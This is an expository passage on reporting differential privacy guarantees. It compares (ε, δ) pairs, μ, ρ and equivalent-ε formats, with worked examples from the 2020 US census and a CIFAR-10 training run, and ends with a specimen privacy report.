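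The same thing happens in model training. A developer with spare memory may raise the sampling rate and add noise until the accountant gives the same ε and δ as before. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) measures how such a change affects the rest of the curve. It considers an attacker who has some prior probability that a person is in the data, sees the output and makes the guess least likely to be wrong. It compares two mechanisms by the largest drop in the attacker's error rate, over all priors, from choosing one instead of the other.

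In one experiment, Kaissis and colleagues started from a run with a 1% sampling rate, 500 steps and noise of 0.54 times the clipping limit, then varied all three settings while keeping every run at (8, 10⁻⁵). The attacker's error rate dropped by up to about 0.12 relative to the first run. It dropped most with high sampling rates and many steps, which current practice also recommends for accuracy. In another experiment with every run at (4, 10⁻⁵), a difference of 0.12 went with a 15% increase in vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct training examples. The calculation gives an upper bound on the success of such attacks, though Kaissis and colleagues note that real attacks almost reach it.

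They also reanalysed seven CIFAR-10 runs that others had trained with different amounts of noise, all at (8, 10⁻⁵). The most accurate run used noise of 3.0 times the clipping limit. Relative to a run with noise of 2.0, the attacker's advantage grew steadily as the noise increased, because the noisier runs also trained for more steps. The most accurate run was therefore not the most private, even though all seven would be reported as (8, 10⁻⁵).

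Long training reduces this problem. With enough steps, the curves of two runs both approach Gaussian curves, and one run is then more private than the other almost everywhere. For two published settings with 1.4 million and 3.4 million steps, Kaissis and colleagues found that the violation of that order was only 0.0008. The drop of 0.12 came from an experiment with much shorter runs, of 500 to 1,500 steps. Its starting run had little noise, which also makes a curve less Gaussian.

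### The 2020 census: 19.61 or 17.44?

The best-known ε in official statistics comes from adding converted (ε, δ) pairs. The U.S. Census Bureau's press release *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (June 2021) announced a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for the file on persons and 2.47 for housing units. It did not mention δ.

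The Bureau's algorithm adds Gaussian noise, restricted to whole numbers, to counts at several geographic levels. The Bureau tracked the privacy loss in ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, rather than in ε. When several releases use the same data, their total ρ is the sum of their ρ values. Terada and colleagues retrieved the exact budgets from the Bureau's certificates and retraced the conversion from ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

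| | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | 2.556 | 17.14 |
| Housing units | 0.075 | 2.47 |
| Sum of the two ε's | | 19.61 |
| Both files, adding ρ first | 2.631 | 17.44 |

Adding the files' ρ values and then converting to ε gives 17.44, the figure in the Bureau's own budget document. For the press release, the Bureau instead converted each file's ρ separately and added the results. Terada and colleagues could tell that it added rounded values, because the unrounded ones sum to 19.618, which would round to 19.62 rather than the published total.

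The two totals also have different δ's, because adding pairs adds their δ's. The total of 19.61 holds at δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the formula gives ε ≈ 17.19 for the combined ρ. Converting to (ε, δ) before adding therefore overstated ε by about 2.4. The noise was the same either way, so this mistake didn't harm anyone's privacy, but it made the protection look weaker than the Bureau could prove.

The choice of δ changes ε by more than the addition does. At the δ of 10⁻⁵ in Desfontaines's list, the same ρ converts to an ε of about 12.7. The noise is the same at both values of δ, although 10⁻⁵ is far above 1/n and 10⁻¹⁰ is about a thirtieth of it. Comparing the census's δ with 1/n therefore tells us only which (ε, δ) pair the writer chose to report.

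### What an attacker could learn from the census

At ε = 19.61, e^ε is about 330 million, so the published pair rules out almost no attack. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calculated in *Consistency and Privacy for the 2020 Census* (2022) that an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate could have a true positive rate of up to 99.9999997% under this pair. JASON concluded that the formal guarantee at this level provides little certainty of protection, but added that the conversion from ρ understates the actual privacy.

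JASON then searched many pairs that follow from ρ = 2.63, but the lowest cap it found was 99.7%, hardly an improvement. The square-root rule gives the same number at a δ of about 0.75. The search failed because the conversion from ρ to pairs was loose, and it would have worked with a tight curve. For example, if the noise were ordinary Gaussian noise with ρ = 2.63, the pair (2.71, 0.34) would cap the true positive rate at 49%.

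A better method skips the pairs and applies the ρ guarantee directly to the attacker's decision. An attacker who turns the published tables into "in" or "out" is processing the output, and processing cannot increase the moments that ρ limits. The two possible answers must therefore satisfy the same limit as the full tables. If the true positive rate is t and the false positive rate is α, then for every order λ above 1,

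ln( t^λ · α^(1−λ) + (1 − t)^λ · (1 − α)^(1−λ) ) / (λ − 1) ≤ ρλ.

The same inequality must hold with t and α swapped. At α = 1% and ρ = 2.631, the order that gives the tightest bound is about 1.1. At that order, both sides equal 2.894 when t = 0.698, so the true positive rate is at most about 70%.

Terada and colleagues computed this limit at three false positive rates. They also treated the whole noise stage as one Gaussian mechanism with μ = √(2ρ) = 2.29 to estimate what an attacker could actually achieve.

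| False positive rate | Cap from the pair (17.44, 10⁻¹⁰) | Cap from ρ | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | above 99.9999% | 69.8% | 48.7% |
| 5% | above 99.9999% | 94.7% | 74.2% |
| 10% | above 99.9999% | 96.2% | 84.4% |

All three columns describe the same noise. The middle column is a proven limit, but it is weaker than the last because a ρ guarantee also covers mechanisms that leak more than Gaussian noise does. The last column is not a proven bound for noise restricted to whole numbers. However, *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics* reports simulating a million runs with a given record and a million without it, using the Bureau's actual settings, and the results match that column to two decimal places at all three rates.

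The table supports Terada and colleagues' conclusion that 19.61 should not be the main basis for judging the census, but it does not show that the protection was strong. An attacker who makes one false accusation in a hundred and finds 49% of the targets does about 49 times better than chance. This is a worst case, because the calculation assumes an attacker who knows every other record in the country, wants to distinguish two specific versions of the remaining record, and sees the noisy counts before the Bureau adjusts them to be consistent.

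The same confusion affects comparisons between the Bureau's test releases. Those of May and September 2020 both had ε = 4.5, and JASON lists a cap of 90.018% for each, so neither figure shows that the mechanism changed. The May release had a pure guarantee, and the September release used Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For Gaussian noise, that pair corresponds to μ of about 0.7, at which an attacker with a 1% false positive rate finds only about 5% of the targets.

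These figures cover only the redistricting data. The Bureau published state population totals and the number of housing units in each block without noise, so the guarantee applies only between datasets that agree on those numbers. JASON pointed out that later tables from the same census forms would add to the privacy loss. Gomez and colleagues report μ = 2.70 for a different budget, which the Bureau released in August 2022, so their value does not correct the 2.29 above.

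## What should a report give besides one pair?

An organisation that runs a mechanism has to decide how much of the mechanism's privacy-loss curve to publish. A single (ε, δ) pair leaves out most of the curve, but a table of fifty pairs is hard to read, and most readers will accept only one or two numbers. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* says people often make the mistake of thinking a mechanism can have only one guarantee, summed up in a single number. It argues that a comprehensive account needs six variants of the definition of differential privacy.

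Gomez and colleagues set three requirements for a reporting format. It should consist of one or two numbers, a smaller number should mean a more private mechanism, and the numbers should accurately describe the mechanisms people use. The whole curve is too long. A single (ε, δ) pair is short, but a smaller ε does not always mean more privacy, and the pair describes model training badly. They conclude that only μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, meets all three requirements.

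### The smallest valid μ

The method starts from the curve that an accountant computes. Software converts this curve into the lowest false negative rate an attacker can reach at each false positive rate, where a false negative means saying "out" about someone who is in the data. The software then takes microseconds to find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve allows the attacker at least as much success at every point.

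The resulting bound can still be loose. Gomez and colleagues call this looseness *regret* and measure it by how far both of an attacker's error rates must shift to get from the true curve to the reported one. Kaissis and colleagues had used the same measure to compare mechanisms.

For example, an attacker who balances the two kinds of error against the training run of the CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 81.4% accuracy makes each error about 22% of the time. The run's (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow both error rates to fall to about 0.06%. The gap is close to the 21.7% regret that Gomez and colleagues report for the pair. The regret for μ = 1.57 is 0.1%.

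| What the report gives | Regret for Laplace noise of scale 1 | Regret for the CIFAR-10 run |
|---|---|---|
| ε of a pure guarantee | 3.43% | no such guarantee |
| One pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 3.42% | 21.7% |
| ρ | 4.83% | 21.8% |
| Rényi bounds at every order | 3.38% | 20.8% |
| μ | 3.70% | 0.1% |
| The whole curve | 0 | 0 |

μ fits the training run far better than the pure ε fits Laplace noise, the textbook example of a pure guarantee. The Rényi row is also striking, since a complete list of moment bounds describes this run hardly better than one pair does.

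If regret is below 0.01, Gomez and colleagues consider μ an essentially complete description. They prove that μ then overstates the largest gap between an attacker's true and false positive rates by at most two percentage points. Their rule of thumb requires at least 400 steps and noise of at least twice the clipping limit. Outside those conditions, a developer has to calculate the regret, because it does not rise or fall steadily with the sampling rate.

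The new search gives a μ that holds for runs of any length, though some researchers think of μ as an approximation that holds only for very long runs, because early work derived it that way. Readers can compare two values of μ without checking the regret, because μ is a valid bound whatever the regret is, whereas an ε means little until the reader knows its δ. This answers the objection that μ with a regret is just another pair of numbers.

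Accountants often add a tiny constant to δ when they cut off large losses. No finite μ is compatible with that constant, so software that searches for μ has to ignore it, and the resulting μ may not hold at very small δ. A developer who relies on a very small δ should therefore also publish the ε that the accountant certifies at that δ.

When μ fits badly, or a mechanism has no finite μ, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as ρ or a table of the curve, alongside ε at a fixed δ. Randomised response is a case of bad fit, with a regret of 0.058 in their example, mostly because μ greatly overstates what an attacker with few false positives can do. Kulynych adds mechanisms that publish only which of several candidates has the highest noisy score, because nobody has a general formula for their curves. PATE, which trains a model on the noisy votes of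 other models, uses these mechanisms.

### Which μ is small enough?

People who set privacy limits have years of experience with ε and almost none with μ. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, translate one into the other through attacks. Under a pure guarantee, the attacker's true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate α. They look for the μ at which the best attack on Gaussian noise reaches exactly that ratio. When α is below 1/(e^ε + 1), the answer is

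μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε · α) − Φ⁻¹(α).

With ε = 1 and α = 1%, the true positive rate may reach 2.7%, and the formula gives μ = 0.40. The answer depends on α:

| False positive rate | μ matching ε = 0.5 | μ matching ε = 1 | μ matching ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 0.001% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Kulynych and Honkela repeat the exercise with two other measures, the share of an attacker's accusations that are correct and the usual conversion at a small δ, and get similar values. They recommend μ = ε/5 as a conservative rule, and μ = ε/3 where low-probability events do not matter. Under the conservative rule, ε = 1 becomes μ = 0.2, so a single headcount gets noise with a standard deviation of 5.

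The rule stops being conservative at very low false positive rates. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of true to false positives grows without limit as the false positive rate falls, so no μ above zero matches a pure guarantee at every rate. At a false positive rate of one in a billion, matching ε = 1 takes a μ of about 0.16, which is below the rule's 0.2.

This conversion is easy to confuse with the one that turns a pure guarantee of ε = 1 into μ = 1.23. Every mechanism with that pure guarantee satisfies the bound μ = 1.23. But a regulator who used 1.23 as a budget would allow Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 on a headcount. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate could then find about 14% of the people in the data, compared with 2.7% under the pure guarantee.

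### An ε for one kind of attack

Terada and colleagues prefer to keep ε and change how it is calculated. Suppose a guarantee caps the attacker's true positive rate at t when the false positive rate is α. The *operationally equivalent ε* is the smallest pure ε that gives the same cap at that α:

ε_α = max( ln(t/α), ln((1 − α)/(1 − t)) ).

The two terms come from the two limits that a pure guarantee puts on an attacker. For a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 and α = 5%, the cap is t = 26%. The first term is ln(5.19), or 1.65, and the second is about 0.25, so the equivalent ε is the larger of the two, 1.65. The usual ε for the same mechanism is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

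Applied to the 2020 census redistricting data, the method gives much smaller figures than the published 19.61:

| False positive rate | Gaussian noise, μ = 1 | Census, proven from ρ | Census, Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.22 | 4.25 | 3.89 |
| 5% | 1.65 | 2.94 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 3.18 | 2.13 |

Starting from the pair (17.44, 10⁻¹⁰) instead of ρ gives an equivalent ε of 17.44 at all three false positive rates, which is 13 to 14.5 higher than the values from ρ. Even the value of 4.25 from ρ at a 1% false positive rate allows an attacker to find 70% of the targets.

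As the false positive rate α increases, the proven census figure falls until α reaches about 5.1% and then rises, because the first term of the formula shrinks while the second grows. The lowest point is where the two terms are equal. Terada and colleagues use this to summarise a whole interval of α with two numbers, the highest and lowest values of the figure. The highest is always at one end of the interval, and the lowest is either at the other end or where the terms are equal. For α from 1% to 10%, the census figure ranges from 2.93 to 4.25.

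Publishers can also influence the equivalent ε through their choice of α, the false positive rate. For μ = 1, it is 1.36 at a 10% false positive rate and 4.0 at one in 100,000, so a publisher who wants a small figure will choose 10%. Terada and colleagues reply that α, unlike δ, describes the attack, because it is the rate of false accusations the attacker will tolerate. That makes the choice easier to argue about, and reporting the range of ε over a stated interval of α leaves less room for picking a flattering value.

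An equivalent ε also does not replace the original guarantee. A mechanism whose equivalent ε is 1.65 at 5% need not satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 1.65, and Gaussian noise does not satisfy it for any ε. Equivalent ε values also cannot be added across releases. Two headcounts, each with μ = 1, have a combined equivalent ε of 2.10 at 5%, while adding their separate values gives 3.29. Terada and colleagues therefore recommend also publishing the original guarantee, for anyone who needs to combine releases, and stating whether it rules out identifying someone with certainty. A guarantee stated in ρ or μ rules this out, but an (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero does not.

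### Laplace against Gaussian noise

Laplace and Gaussian noise with the same variance are a good test of these formats, because their curves cross. The equivalent ε gets the order right at each rate:

| False positive rate | Equivalent ε, Laplace noise | Equivalent ε, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000 | 1.662 |
| 5% | 1.000 | 1.248 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.040 |
| 25% | 0.928 | 0.719 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.735 |

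Reporting the Gaussian noise as an (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes Laplace noise look better at every rate, but comparing the smallest valid μ's makes Gaussian noise look better at every rate. Terada and colleagues tried four other small values of δ for the pair, and Laplace noise still looked better.

The example counts against using μ alone, but the method of Gomez and colleagues already includes a check that catches the problem. They report a regret of 3.7% for μ on this Laplace mechanism, well above the 1% threshold, so by their advice its publisher should give a table of the curve. They describe the regret check as optional, but it is essential when comparing different kinds of noise.

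The reporting format also affects how much noise people add. Researchers who compare the accuracy of Laplace and Gaussian noise often set both to the same ε, with a tiny δ for the Gaussian. Terada and colleagues say that studies of Japanese and other official statistics have done this, including some of their own. For a headcount at ε = 1, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. In Gomez and colleagues' conversion table, (1, 10⁻⁹) corresponds to μ = 0.18, so Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 5.6, four times as much. But at a 1% false positive rate, an attacker finds only 1.6% of the people in the data under this Gaussian noise, compared with 2.7% under Laplace noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 2.5 would give the attacker the same success as Laplace noise at that rate. Gaussian noise is still less accurate for a single count, but more than half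 of the apparent difference comes from comparing the two at the same ε.

### The whole curve and the original settings

An organisation can avoid choosing a summary by publishing the whole curve as a chart, a table or a data file. A table of closely spaced points is nearly as good as the exact curve, and other people can combine it with later releases. But a curve is harder to compare and explain than a number. Terada and colleagues cite the final NIST guidelines of March 2025 both for this drawback and for the drawback of a single pair, which can greatly overstate what an attacker can do when δ is tiny.

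Even a complete curve can overstate the risk slightly. The neighbouring datasets that are easiest to tell apart may change with the false positive rate. Together, the (ε, δ) pairs fill in the dips between those cases, so the limit they give can be higher than any single attack reaches. A list of caps or equivalent ε's, one for each false positive rate, avoids this problem.

Publishing the settings behind the curve takes almost no effort. For DP-SGD, these are the sampling rate, the noise relative to the clipping limit and the number of steps. Gomez and colleagues could reanalyse the CIFAR-10 run, and Terada and colleagues could trace the census figure of 19.61, only because the settings were public. When accounting methods improve, others can use the settings to recompute ε, which they couldn't do from the published ε alone.

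The draft NIST guidelines by Near and Darais give the simplest rules for comparing guarantees. Two guarantees with the same ε but different δ are not directly comparable, and neither are two with the same ε and δ but different protected units. Two guarantees with different ε's and δ's are comparable if a formula converts one into the other. Readers can convert them only if the publisher gives the parameter the formula starts from, such as ρ, or the settings. NIST says that the lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to adopt, and gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible.

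### What experts would put on a label

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 specialists about a possible privacy label for differentially private releases, modelled on food nutrition labels. The specialists had worked with differential privacy for 7.5 years on average, and several had helped design systems for the US government or large companies. Near, one of the interview study's researchers, also co-wrote the NIST guidelines.

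They agreed most about the protected unit, which seven said people often overlook. All seven who rated it for technical readers considered it important, as did all three who rated δ for them. For the general public, eight of the ten who rated ε wanted to include it, compared with six of eight for the protected unit and one of three for δ. One argued that the public needs no explanation of a δ set very small by common agreement. Another wanted δ on the label because a publisher could otherwise hide a poor guarantee behind a good ε.

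The specialists agreed much less on what δ should be. One suggested 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, another 1/(n · log n), and a third 1/√n. For a million people, 1/√n is 0.001, a thousand times larger than 1/n. At that δ, a mechanism that publishes records at random could expose a thousand people. Since experts differ this much, a label should give the value of δ and the reason for it.

Dibia and colleagues proposed a label with two layers, a short one for everybody and a detailed one for specialists. Ten of the 12 liked it, and the other two wanted a third layer for readers in between, such as demographers. Four of the five who said where ε belongs put it on the first layer, and all three who placed δ put it there too. Several warned against relying too heavily on numbers, because people would compare them and could draw wrong conclusions. For technical readers, the specialists mentioned statistical error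 rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the same false positive rates at which Terada and colleagues evaluated the census.

The study is evidence of what specialists consider important. It did not test whether anyone understands such a label, and many of its counts include only two or three people. Dibia and colleagues review earlier research which found that people with weak numerical skills struggle even with risk formats designed for the public.

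### Reasons to keep ε and δ

Replacing (ε, δ) altogether would have drawbacks. Guidelines, privacy budgets and public lists of deployments already use ε, and researchers have rough conventions for it, such as treating an ε below 10 as acceptable in machine learning. One of Dibia and colleagues' specialists called ε a "Rosetta Stone" for the different kinds of differential privacy. Terada and colleagues also stay with the ε scale because μ and ρ are not directly comparable with it.

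For some mechanisms, a report also has to give ε and δ, because a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero does not imply any finite μ. Researchers often have only such a pair for propose-test-release and for methods that adjust the noise to the dataset. Thresholded lists of categories have no finite μ, and δ is the most important number to report for them.

Publishing ε alongside μ is easy. For a mechanism with a given μ, Kulynych and Honkela list these values:

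| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁷ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Each format has a different weakness, which is why a good report combines several:

| Format | How much of the curve it keeps | Does a smaller number mean more privacy? | What a reader needs |
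|---|---|---|---|
| One (ε, δ) pair | One point | Only at equal δ, and not if the curves cross | A sense of the ε scale |
| μ | Almost all for long training runs, less for Laplace noise | Yes, if the regret is small for both mechanisms | An explanation of μ |
| Equivalent ε at one false positive rate | One point on the attacker's curve | Yes, at that rate | A sense of ε and of false positives |
| Range of equivalent ε | The highest and lowest values in an interval | Yes, if the ranges do not overlap | The same |
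| Whole curve | All of it | No single number to compare | A chart or software |
| Original settings | All of it, after a calculation | No | An accountant |

### A specimen report

The example below is for the CIFAR-10 classifier and uses the settings that Gomez and colleagues analysed, including their assumption of Poisson sampling. The ε values and attack limits follow from their μ.

| Item | Entry |
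|---|---|
| Protected unit | One training image |
| Neighbouring datasets | One image added or removed |
| Sampling | Poisson, with each image entering each batch with probability 0.328 |
| Noise | Normal, with a standard deviation of 9.4 times the clipping limit |
| Steps | 2,000 |
| Published output | The final model; the guarantee also covers every intermediate model |
| Accountant | Numerical, using the connect-the-dots method, with the software version and error limits |
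| Main δ, with reason | 10⁻⁷, which is 1/200 of 1/n for 50,000 images |
| ε at the main δ | 8.96 |
| ε at other δ's | 7.45 at 10⁻⁵ and 10.24 at 10⁻⁹ |
| μ | 1.57, with a regret of 0.001 |
| Most an attacker can find | 6% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 22% at 1% and 61% at 10% |
| Equivalent ε | 1.81 to 3.11 for false positive rates from 1% to 10% |

The three ε's belong to a single run. The ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is included because most published CIFAR-10 results use that δ, and the ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ lets readers compare the run with others that use a stricter δ. Readers can calculate ε at another δ from μ. The sampling entry has to describe what the code does, which is often shuffling rather than Poisson sampling.

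The first layer of a two-layer label could give the protected unit, the main ε and δ, and one sentence about attacks: "Someone who mistakes 1% of the images left out of training for training images can identify at most 22% of the images used." The second layer would contain all the other entries.

A report on a thresholded list of search queries would omit μ and instead give the threshold, the number of queries each person can contribute, and the δ at which the curve levels off, with a note that increasing ε further does not reduce this δ.
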